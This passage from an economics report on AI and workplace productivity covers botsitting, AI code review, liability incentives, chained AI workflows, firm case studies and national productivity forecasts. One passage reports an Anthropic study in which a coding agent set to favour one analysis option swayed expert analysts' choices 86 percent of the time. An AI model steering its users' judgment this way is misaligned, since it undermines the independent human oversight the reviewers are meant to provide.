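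These figures are shares, however, and the company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the workforce. If these changes happened over roughly the same period, then for every 100 people it started with, the company had about 13 technical juniors at the start and 24 at the end. So Anthropic was probably training more juniors than before, but far fewer for each senior who might need replacing.

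People at the 58 companies that Anthropic interviewed described a similar pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. A firm can hire only seniors as long as other firms train juniors. If most firms did the same, experienced reviewers would become scarcer and more expensive in ten or fifteen years. Whether that would matter depends on how much checking AI can do by then.

Anthropic's study deserves extra caution because the company sells the product it is studying. Outsiders can't check the figures because the company released no raw data. Its employees are unusually skilled with AI, and one described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. That pressure could inflate the agent hours and the amount of unread output, because people may start sessions whose results they don't need. Still, the study probably isn't only advertising, since the company stresses that agents spend most of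 their time waiting and that fewer of its technical hires are juniors.

### What "botsitting" measures

News headlines about the Anthropic study used the word "botsitting", but the best-known figure for it comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). Glean, which sells workplace AI systems, published the report. It surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who mostly work on a computer. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026, so it predates the agents that people use now.

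Workers said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, or 37 percent of their time with it. This included 2.3 hours giving AI background information, 2.2 hours supervising its output, 1.7 hours fixing problems, and a little time cleaning up and switching between tools. Only the time spent supervising output clearly counts as verification. Better access to a firm's files could reduce the time spent giving background information, and Glean sells products that provide such access.

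The survey also reports that AI saves workers about 11 hours a week, but it may not be valid to subtract 6.4 hours from that and conclude that 4.6 are left. Workers said AI automates 27 percent of their output, and 27 percent of a 40-hour week is about 11 hours, so the saving may just be that answer converted into hours. Getting a quarter of their output from AI doesn't necessarily save workers a quarter of their time.

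Some of this time is useful. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those who reported the least success. Checking may be part of why AI helped the more successful group.

Many workers skip the checking. About 41 percent said they sometimes hand in AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12 percent said they knowingly hand in output they believe is wrong. Hinds and colleagues also give a figure of 69 percent, but it includes people who blame AI for their own mistakes and people who use unapproved tools, even if they carefully check every line of the output.

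Human review doesn't always limit output, because people under pressure can let unchecked work through. The problems appear later, when a product breaks or a colleague loses a morning dealing with them.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

An AI system that can write code can also read it, and it doesn't get tired however many pull requests it reviews. Firms already use AI for code review on a large scale. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay for software engineers, cites GitHub's report that its Copilot tool has done more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent.

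The evidence on speed is encouraging but limited. After Jellyfish switched on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, they completed more than twice as many pull requests. The company says they didn't work more or write more code, but changed how they shipped it. Splitting the same code into twice as many pull requests would double the count without producing more software, though smaller pull requests may be easier to review and less likely to break something. Results from 18 people at a company that sells engineering analytics aren't enough to predict what would happen at 718 firms.

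Speeding up review is also easier than improving the drafts. If reviewers are slow because agents' drafts have become worse, a second AI that approves them faster won't make the drafts better. An AI reviewer helps if it catches faults and the first agent fixes them before a person reads the draft. In the earlier analyst example, this lowers $r$, the share of drafts that fail, which raises output even though each human check still takes two hours.

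The number of faults an AI reviewer misses matters most, and the data on it is poor. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge, described earlier, passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Design work is harder to judge than code, which a computer can at least run. The equal reversal rates at Anthropic are more favourable, but people and agents could both review that code, so the rates don't measure what an AI reviewer catches on its own.

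Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems can miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10 percent of its outputs, and a reviewing agent catches 80 percent of those errors. If the reviewer misses errors at random, 2 percent of outputs still contain a serious error after one review and 0.4 percent after two.

Now suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares. One review leaves errors in 6 percent of outputs, and a second reduces this to 5.2 percent. Adding more copies can't bring the rate below 5 percent, because each one will approve the misunderstood work. A firm that counts approvals will therefore think its output is getting safer.

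A reviewer built on a different model should share fewer of these mistakes. Tests written before the agent starts work can catch some of them, and a person who knows what the client wanted can catch others. The aim is therefore to use human attention where it adds the most. If AI could safely clear 70 percent of changes, the same people could handle more than three times as many in total, but the firm would have to know which 70 percent to trust.

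Human reviewers also have blind spots, and AI can influence them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of the available options, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent we would expect with two options and no influence from the agent.

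The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught a plain error. But the result weakens the assumption that a person in charge of an analysis makes its important decisions independently. A firm that pays for human approval may be getting a review that mostly repeats the agent's choices. Reviewers could counter this by writing down their own choice before seeing the agent's, though that would take up some of the time the agent saved.

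### Who answers for unchecked work

Because an AI system can't lose a licence or pay damages, people and firms still have to answer for the result, which gives them a reason to keep checking even when AI rarely makes mistakes. But this incentive is weak when other people bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can then profit from releasing work that nobody has verified.

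Suppose a firm earns $100 from an AI-written safety report that costs $30 to check properly. Without the check, 5 percent of reports contain an error that does $1,000 of damage, of which the firm pays only $200. The firm keeps $70 if it checks the report and an average of $90 if it doesn't, so it skips the check. Counting everyone's losses, though, an unchecked report is worth only $50 on average. If the firm were liable for the full $1,000, it would keep only that $50 by skipping the check, so it would check.

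The example assumes that checking catches every error. If AI cut the error rate from 5 to 1 percent, an unchecked report would be worth $90 even with full liability, and the firm would be right to stop checking. The need for human review therefore depends on how common errors are, how much damage they do and what a check costs, all of which vary by type of work.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling guarantees for AI's work, much as insurers cover buildings. Customers would not need to check each output, because the seller would pay if something went wrong. But to set a price, the seller needs to know how often serious errors get through. Few firms have good records of this, and collecting them for rare disasters might take years.

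## Redesigning workflows and organisations around AI

Review is only one of the steps in producing a piece of work. A sales report may also need data from another department, charts from a colleague and a manager's approval. If a firm gives its staff AI but keeps all of those steps and handoffs, most of the delays remain. Workflow redesign means changing the order of steps, the handoffs and the division of roles so that the firm can use AI's work.

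### Chains of AI steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 paper by Demirer, Horton and three other economists, explains why the layout of a process can matter more than AI's skill at any one step. In the model, work is a fixed sequence of steps, and a person can do each step by hand or have AI do it and then check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps as a "chain", passing its work straight from one to the next, so that a person checks only the last step.

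Its main example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could keep the first and last steps, give AI the three in the middle, and check only the draft.

A case with invented numbers shows what this saves. Suppose an insurer's monthly claims report takes five steps, and a person needs 20 minutes for each. Using AI takes 30 minutes of a person's time per attempt, for writing the instructions and checking the result, whether the attempt covers one step or all five. If the result is wrong, AI starts again. When AI gets each step right with probability $q$, a chain of $n$ steps takes on average

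$$\frac{30}{q^{\,n}}$$

minutes of human time. Taken one at a time, the person is better at every step, because even a perfect AI would need 30 minutes of attention to save 20 minutes of work. But a chain of five steps needs only one check. The table shows the average human time per report.

| AI's success rate per step | AI does every step, a person checks each one | Best arrangement | Steps AI does in the best arrangement |
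|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 214 minutes | 100 minutes | none |
| 78% | 192 | 100 | none |
| 80% | 188 | 92 | five |
| 90% | 167 | 51 | five |
| 95% | 158 | 39 | five |
| 100% | 150 | 30 | five |

A firm that adds AI to its old process and checks every step would be better off without AI, no matter how good the AI gets. If the firm checks only the finished report, an AI with a 95 percent success rate cuts the time needed to produce it from 100 minutes to 39.

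The gains also come unevenly. As AI's success rate rises from 70 to 78 percent, the firm still does best by ignoring it. Slightly above 78 percent, the firm should hand over four steps at once, and it should hand over the fifth at about 79 percent. The time per report doesn't drop suddenly when the firm first switches, because both ways of working then take about 100 minutes. But reorganising has its own costs, so a real firm would wait until the saving exceeded them, and its output per hour would then jump. The paper links this to the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before the gains from a new technology arrive.

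All of this assumes that the final check takes no longer for five steps than for one. Someone who reads a finished report may not notice that AI used last year's data in the first step. If finding such errors means retracing the work, the check takes longer. At a 95 percent success rate, the chain is no longer worthwhile once each attempt takes more than 77 minutes of human time.

Handoffs between people add time. Suppose two employees share the report, one doing three steps and the other two, and passing it on takes 15 minutes. The report takes 115 minutes by hand, 83 minutes if each employee uses AI for their own part at a 95 percent success rate, and 39 minutes if one of them oversees the whole chain. More than half of the possible saving comes from changing the jobs. But the remaining employee has to understand the whole report well enough to judge it, and the paper includes the higher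 pay or training that such a broad job may require as a cost.

To test the theory, Demirer, Horton and their co-authors combined the US government's lists of job tasks with exposure ratings and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The steps AI performs tend to be consecutive. When two occupations have the same share of exposed steps, AI does substantially less of the work in the one where those steps are scattered. When two occupations share a similar step, AI is also more likely to do it in the one where it already does the neighbouring steps.

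Steps are harder to hand over to AI when they are scattered among other work. In teaching, for example, a lecturer can have AI research a topic, find examples and draft the slides in one go, but a tutor needs the same kinds of material in small pieces between a student's questions.

These results fit the theory, but they come from a language model's description of how each job is done, not from observing workers. AI may also do neighbouring steps because they share some other feature, such as being done on a computer. The data is therefore better evidence that the order of steps matters than of how much a firm would gain by changing it.

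### Three approaches at Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's November 2026 report describes companies' attempts to redesign workflows and organisations around AI. The report draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and start-ups.

All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, so the sample leaves out firms that gave up on Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to be representative. The interviewees also judged the benefits themselves. The interviews are useful for learning how projects succeed or fail, but not how often.

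Anthropic distinguishes three approaches. Managers can choose a process and have it automated, employees can experiment with tools of their own, or the company can reorganise jobs around AI.

Top-down automation can fail even when the software works. At one law firm, a senior developer took less than a week to build an agent for conflict-of-interest checks, which make sure the firm doesn't act for two opposing sides. Lawyers could ask for a check in plain language, and the agent ran the necessary software. But the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who run the checks. The staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and went back to its old process, according to 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's account of Anthropic's study of 58 companies.

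In this case AI saved time for one group by giving more work to another. The firm might still have benefited, since a lawyer's hour usually costs more than a clerk's. But to get that benefit, it would probably have had to hire another checker or pay the existing ones more, as well as adopt the software.

Bottom-up experimentation avoids some of this conflict because the people who build the tools want to use them. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates. Some of these amateur programmers didn't know they were writing in a language called Python until Claude told them, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

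Such tools often stay with the person who made them, and they can also move work onto colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that an enthusiast sends to the IT team. If the sender spends one minute producing the instructions and each of ten recipients spends ten minutes working out what the sender wants, the recipients together spend more than an hour and a half so that the sender can save time.

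The third approach changes the jobs themselves. Some companies combined the work of product managers, designers, programmers and testers into one role. Others had one salesperson handle a customer from first contact through later support. Both changes remove handoffs, as in the insurer's report.

Companies can also keep a job but change its tasks. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and compile a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the manager spends the time discussing the project's larger problems with clients. Other companies have moved staff towards code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions, which have to keep up with much faster programming.

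The uses that interviewees valued most tended to involve more reorganisation, as the chain model would predict. But the value could also have led to the reorganisation, because a company is more likely to rearrange jobs around a tool that has already proved valuable. The same person often described both the value and the reorganisation, and a manager who had merged departments would have reason to think it was worthwhile.

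Interviewees said who benefited from many of the AI uses. Of those uses, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and only 7 percent directly helped employees. One percent gave employees more time off. According to Faisal, about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products or created new ones.

More output from one department can also be useless to the company. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages. Translation and support are complements, so the company didn't benefit from almost free translation without the staff to support it.

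### Evidence from outside Anthropic's customers

Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than twenty companies for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly large employers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Companies used AI to speed up near-routine tasks that crowded out more valuable work, to predict what experts in several departments would say about a draft, and to help beginners with unfamiliar work.

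The most mature projects addressed problems that the company had wanted to solve before generative AI existed, and they combined AI with other technologies. They often also had the support of experts close to the work. The law firm's agent lacked at least that support.

The MIT study puts less emphasis on redesigning jobs than Anthropic's does, although jobs changed anyway. Workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them, much as machinists did when computers began to control milling machines. Some customer service staff now watch a bot talk to customers and step in when necessary. Armstrong and Shah saw only the early stages of expansion, and companies that let researchers in are probably more confident in their projects than most. Even so, the study found that companies were still struggling to move beyond pilots three years after ChatGPT's release.

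*AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios article (Peck, 2026), includes similar accounts from executives. Brian Elliott, an executive in residence at the workplace consulting firm Charter, said that almost every company has employees who report gains that never show up in the company's results, or even a department's. AI has sped up writing code, but not deciding what to do with it. At a private dinner, one human resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it.

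Consultants benefit when companies believe they need to transform themselves, and Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that AI was bringing in a lot of business. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, also found little effect on companies. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

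In a late-2025 survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80 percent of more than 500 technical leaders said that AI agents had already brought measurable financial returns. These leaders were close to the technology and may have been judging their own projects. A project can also have a high return while barely changing the company's total costs. If a firm with $100 million in annual costs spends $50,000 on an agent that saves it $80,000, the project returns 60 percent but lowers the firm's costs by only 0.03 percent.

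In *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, Loran (2026) contrasts that figure with the 37 percent of companies that see a gain in profit. The gap is suggestive, but one figure is a share of employees and the other a share of companies. Profit is also an imperfect measure of output, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

### The obstacles inside a firm

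In Anthropic's survey, 46 percent of technical leaders named integration with existing systems as a challenge, 42 percent named data quality and 39 percent named managing change. The survey covers firms that were seriously considering agents, so it probably misses those whose legal departments stopped them from getting that far.

Data is often the first problem. Armstrong and Shah report that companies worried early on that confidential information typed into a chatbot could reach a competitor, and many blocked ChatGPT on their networks. Even when AI has access to a company's data, the data may be out of date. One chief investment officer in Anthropic's interviews found that an AI-written financial forecast rested on old assumptions. Some companies have responded by building shared data stores and secure places to run software, so that sales and operations staff can query the same records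 and use AI to make their own tools.

Old software is harder to replace because a working prototype may be only the first step. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' contributions to 401(k) plans, a type of US retirement account, have gone into the right funds. Doing the check by hand meant comparing records from dozens of systems and providers, and could take 80 hours. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the company needed an outside supplier to build the official version, and months later nobody was using it.

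Someone also has to maintain what AI builds. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after comparing it with ready-made software at $30 to $100 a month. Even at the top price, avoiding the subscription saves only $1,200 a year, enough for 24 hours of maintenance at $50 an hour. An agent that could reliably maintain its own code would change this calculation.

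Approval rules can stop a project that has good data and working software. Banks worry about being hacked, and about having to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want. Hornby told Peck that companies which might be liable are stopping. This may be sensible. If an agent saves a bank 50 cents per transaction but makes a $200 mistake in one of every 300, the bank loses about 17 cents per transaction on average. The bank needs to know the error rate to decide, but it can't easily measure the rate without letting the agent handle some real transactions. A trial with a low spending limit would be one way to do that.

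Incentives are a problem even when everyone agrees the tool works. One company introduced an agent that analyses applications before a person reviews them. The company wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases, which would have let it cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers could already finish a case in two minutes, while others took more than ten. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards as an incentive.

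A reviewer on a fixed salary who goes from 20 cases a day to 40 earns half as much per case. If the company raised the reviewer's pay by 20 percent, its labour cost per case would still fall by 40 percent, so a raise could benefit both sides. However, paying purely by the case could make reviews worse, because it could reward two-minute reviews in which the reviewer just accepts the agent's recommendation.

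Workers can also keep the gains by hiding them. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners refused to share the method, calling it a trade secret. Secrecy is a reasonable response for these workers, because people who save time are given more work. It also keeps some of AI's productivity gains out of the employer's accounts, although the workers still value the free time.

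Outright resistance is strongest where a company needs experts to help automate their own work by writing the instructions, designing the process and judging whether the output is good enough. One employee compared this to building their own coffin. Managers can make resistance worse by monitoring people closely. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. In one company, supervisors start the day with AI-written reports on each employee's workload and errors, and can ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour.

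Companies sometimes respond by replacing people. Interviewees at five of Anthropic's customers said their companies had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. Peck quotes the head of a recruitment firm as saying that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 percent of their executives because those executives can't lead the change. New managers may approve projects faster, but they need time to learn how the business works. Dismissals also give the remaining experts another reason not to share what they know.

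### Whether agents can do the integration themselves

The argument for faster change is that AI can remove many of these obstacles itself. An agent that can operate old software through its ordinary screens doesn't need a special connection, and inconsistent records are less of a problem if it can read documents in any format. Companies may then benefit from AI without years of preparation.

The same interviews that document the obstacles also provide some evidence for this. The law firm's developer needed less than a week to build an agent that worked with the firm's existing software. Faisal reports that, of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets and chasing documents. Much of this work exists only because a company's systems aren't connected.

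Agents aren't yet reliable enough to take over such work everywhere. On AutomationBench, the test of business workflows described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 41 or 69 percent, depending on who ran the test. That is too low for running payroll unsupervised, but high enough for many jobs where a person can quickly check the result, such as whether a file has arrived.

Better agents could settle some of the disputes about who does what. If the law firm's agent had been able to handle complicated conflict checks by itself, it would have created no extra work for the staff, though they might then have worried about losing their jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes a similar possibility for tutoring, where AI is of little help with scattered steps but could take over the whole session once it can reliably chain them all.

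Some obstacles would remain, because they come from people's interests and legal duties. An AI agent can draft a new division of roles, but it can't accept a bank's legal liability or make a department head give up staff. Peck notes that Anthropic's filing to go public lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. Lawyers try to include every possible risk in such filings, so the mention doesn't show how serious Anthropic thinks this one is.

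### Firms that start with AI

A new firm can design each job around what AI can already do, because it has no old processes to protect and no employees who would have to give up long-held roles. If such firms grow quickly, the economy could reorganise through competition while older companies are still deciding how to change their approval rules.

Six start-ups that Anthropic interviewed estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many people. The chief operating officer of one start-up said it spent 90 percent of its operating budget on AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and 10 percent on people.

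The two figures don't fit together very well. If a company spends $90,000 on tokens and $10,000 on people, employing four times as many people instead would cost only $40,000. To justify the token bill on cost alone, AI would have to do the work of nine times the company's current staff. The start-up may well be far from average, or may value speed more than cost, and its operating budget may leave out the founders and engineers. But spending most of a budget on AI is not evidence of high productivity.

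In broader data, Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms and at more productive ones. Younger firms may use AI more partly because they are more often in software and other fields where it is useful, so we can't tell from this pattern how much they gain from having no old processes.

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is still the bottleneck at Anthropic, the best-documented firm that has organised itself around AI. Organising around AI therefore removes old handoffs, but people still need to make decisions.

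In the same study, Anthropic imagines single-person start-ups whose founders direct large numbers of agents and earn billions. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The one-person company is speculation, and a founder who directs thousands of agents would face the same limit on attention as Anthropic's engineers, unless the agents could coordinate well enough to manage one another, which is the second threshold that Imas, Koh and Legg describe.

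Even very productive new firms have little effect on the whole economy until they grow. If firms that produce four times as much per worker employ 1 percent of workers, total output is about 3 percent higher than if they were ordinary firms. If they employ 10 percent, it is 30 percent higher, provided customers want that much more of what the firms make. A software start-up can reach millions of customers without hiring many people, so its share of employment may stay small. A new hospital or building company needs premises, licences and skilled staff for each place it serves, however well it uses AI.

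## What forecasts and national productivity figures show

If bottlenecks, scarce skill and slow reorganisation hold AI back, its effect on national productivity should be small for now, and so far it seems to be. But the effect would also look small if few firms used AI seriously, if the statistics missed its benefits, or if AI saved little time. Forecasters disagree about the effect. Two well-known forecasts from 2024 used the same formula, but one result was ten times the other.

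### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecast how much AI would add to US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. By Hulten's theorem, the gain is roughly the share of costs that AI affects multiplied by the saving on those costs. Acemoglu builds this up from four numbers:

- AI can do or speed up about 20 percent of tasks, according to the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
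- Using AI will be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task, the average of 40 percent in a writing experiment and 14 percent in a study of customer support.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.20\times 0.23\times 0.27\times 0.535\approx 0.0066$$

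AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and makes them about 14 percent cheaper. That adds 0.66 percent to total factor productivity over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because the steps are known and anyone can see whether they worked. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because it depends on a lot of context, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowers the forecast to 0.53 percent over ten years. This would be the result if, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and saved a quarter as much as the others.

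Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same formula using their own reading of the evidence and get between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. To illustrate with round numbers that are not Aghion and Bunel's own, suppose AI affects 60 percent of tasks, is profitable for half of them and saves 40 percent of their labour cost. Each of these numbers is one and a half to three times Acemoglu's value, but together they raise the forecast almost tenfold, to 0.64 points a year.

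Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect from earlier technologies. AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points if it matched the US computer boom of the late 1990s, and by 1.3 points if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s.

Evidence from 2026 shows that some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 20 percent figure is too low, because the ratings behind it predate AI agents, and models now match professionals on most GDPval tasks. The 23 percent figure is probably also too low, because it describes vision systems that a firm would have to build or adapt, while an office can now rent a general-purpose model by the month. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year.

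The 27 percent saving is harder to judge. Agents can save far more time on a task than the chatbots in those experiments did, but the software firms Chen and Stratton studied got little extra finished work from them. Acemoglu's lower estimate of the saving on hard tasks has held up best, because AI still does much worse at open-ended work.

Workers' reports of time saved by AI already imply a larger rise in TFP than Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade, if the workers judged their savings correctly and turned the time into output. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9 percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. Even if no one else saved any time, that averages at least 43 minutes per worker, or 1.8 percent of a 40-hour week. With Acemoglu's labour share, this would raise TFP by about 1 percent.

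### Newer forecasts

Most later forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study for the OECD, also starts from savings on individual tasks. It then accounts for likely adoption rates and purchases between industries, and estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and related work and suggests 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States. The projected gains for the other G7 economies are up to 50 percent smaller.

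Haskel and Corrado start from investment instead of tasks. They look at what firms spend on software, data and other intangible assets, and at how much that spending has added to growth in the past. Haskel's central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a talk abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. Labour productivity, or output per hour, also rises when workers get more equipment, so these numbers should be higher than TFP forecasts.

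None of these forecasts covers AI that greatly speeds up research or takes over most work. The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have begun to work through more dramatic scenarios, which its chair called illustrative and not forecasts (EconoTimes, *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs*, 2026).

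### Recent growth in the United States

US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Within that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, that annual rate was only 0.3 percent.

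Output per hour can rise without any improvement in technology. If a restaurant is full every night instead of half empty, its cooks and ovens produce more per hour. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore estimate how intensively firms use people and machines, and subtract the effect. They can't observe effort directly, so they infer it mainly from changes in hours per worker.

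Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares recent growth with two earlier periods.

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for intensity of use | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Annual growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but growth in total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use workers and equipment, has risen by only 0.2 points. Investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment account for 1.3 points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour. Over three and a quarter years, an extra 0.2 points a year adds up to about 0.65 percent, almost exactly what Acemoglu expected from AI in ten years. This does little to support his forecast, because nobody knows how much of the increase came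 from AI.

*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) finds an even smaller change in the San Francisco Fed's data, with adjusted TFP growing by 1.16 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.11 percent over the past ten years. Its figures differ from Li's, possibly because the Fed revises its data, but neither comparison shows a productivity boom.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) most recently estimates that TFP grew by 1.1 percent before the adjustment, and fell by 0.42 percent after it, in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures ranged from growth of 2.35 percent to a fall of 2.19 percent, at annual rates. American technology can't have got worse that quickly, so a single year of this series is weak evidence about AI. The series also ends before the strong third quarter.

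Longer averages are more reliable, but they respond slowly. *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026) shows a ten-year average of labour productivity growth, with a large rise from electrification and a smaller one from the internet. Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, says AI "doesn't look quite there" yet. But six of the ten years in the latest average came before ChatGPT.

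The United States has had faster productivity growth than many other rich economies. Firms in Britain or Germany can buy mostly the same AI models, so access to AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which covered all three countries, found that AI had little effect on firms' productivity.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI affects national figures in two ways. Firms can use it to produce more or build the data centres that run it. Construction counts as output immediately, even if nobody ever uses the data centre.

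Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion in 10 billion hours, or $100 an hour. It then adds $20 billion of data-centre work that needs only 0.1 billion hours. Output per hour rises by about 1 percent, to about $101, even though no office or factory has become more efficient. Imported chips would not count towards the $20 billion, because GDP excludes imports.

The fund manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise in output per hour to this kind of building, together with almost no growth in employment. Total factor productivity is a better guide to the effect of using AI because it subtracts the contribution of extra capital. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board examine the effects of building and using AI separately. They find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, but that AI's effect on national productivity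 still appears small. They think most of the recent pickup comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

If AI use had caused the pickup in productivity growth, the industries that use AI most should have sped up most. Li reports that adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services' contribution to US productivity growth rose more than any other industry's between the years before the pandemic and 2024 and 2025, but the contributions of the other three did not rise.

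The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more positive, finding that output per hour in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. The two results measure different things over different periods. An industry can become more productive without adding more to the national total, for instance if it shrinks as a share of the economy. The information sector also includes software publishers, so some of its growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

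### The productivity J-curve

Firms may also be preparing for gains that have not arrived yet. To use a new technology well, they have to train people, rewrite procedures and try things that fail. Productivity statistics include the hours spent on this work but mostly omit the value it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises, in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of output. Ten of them spend a year training colleagues and redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The next year, everyone returns to production and makes 1.15 units each. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, though each employee makes only 15 percent more than before the firm adopted AI. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

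In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, new technology is almost worthless to a firm until the firm has built the know-how to use it. When the best available technology improves by 1 percent, firms increase their spending on know-how by about 7 percent, and measured TFP at first falls by about 0.4 percent. If the technology turns out to be disappointing, firms in the model find that they have prepared too much and cut their investment, which pushes the economy into a slump.

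Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan consider today's combination of surging AI investment and ordinary TFP growth consistent with the start of a J-curve. But the same pattern would appear if AI contributed nothing to productivity. They also assumed, rather than estimated, that know-how and technology are strong complements.

More direct evidence comes from US manufacturing, where McElheran and colleagues (cited by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan) found that factories adopting industrial AI lost productivity at first and later grew faster than others. That study covers the years before ChatGPT. For newer tools, Fortune (2026) reports that executives perceive bigger gains than their firms' revenue shows. The output may be delayed, or the executives may be too optimistic.

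The J-curve would have to be very large to hide an AI boom. Steady spending on know-how lowers measured output once, but it doesn't lower growth year after year. To hide an extra point of growth every year, the uncounted spending would have to rise by 1 percent of GDP every year. If that spending were all staff time, and labour receives 65 percent of income, the average worker would need to spend an extra 37 minutes a week building know-how in the first year, 74 in the second, and so on. Few US employees told Ipsos that their employer had offered AI training. Reorganising also takes time outside formal training, but a hidden boom of that size seems unlikely so far.

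### Frey's argument that AI will fall short of computers

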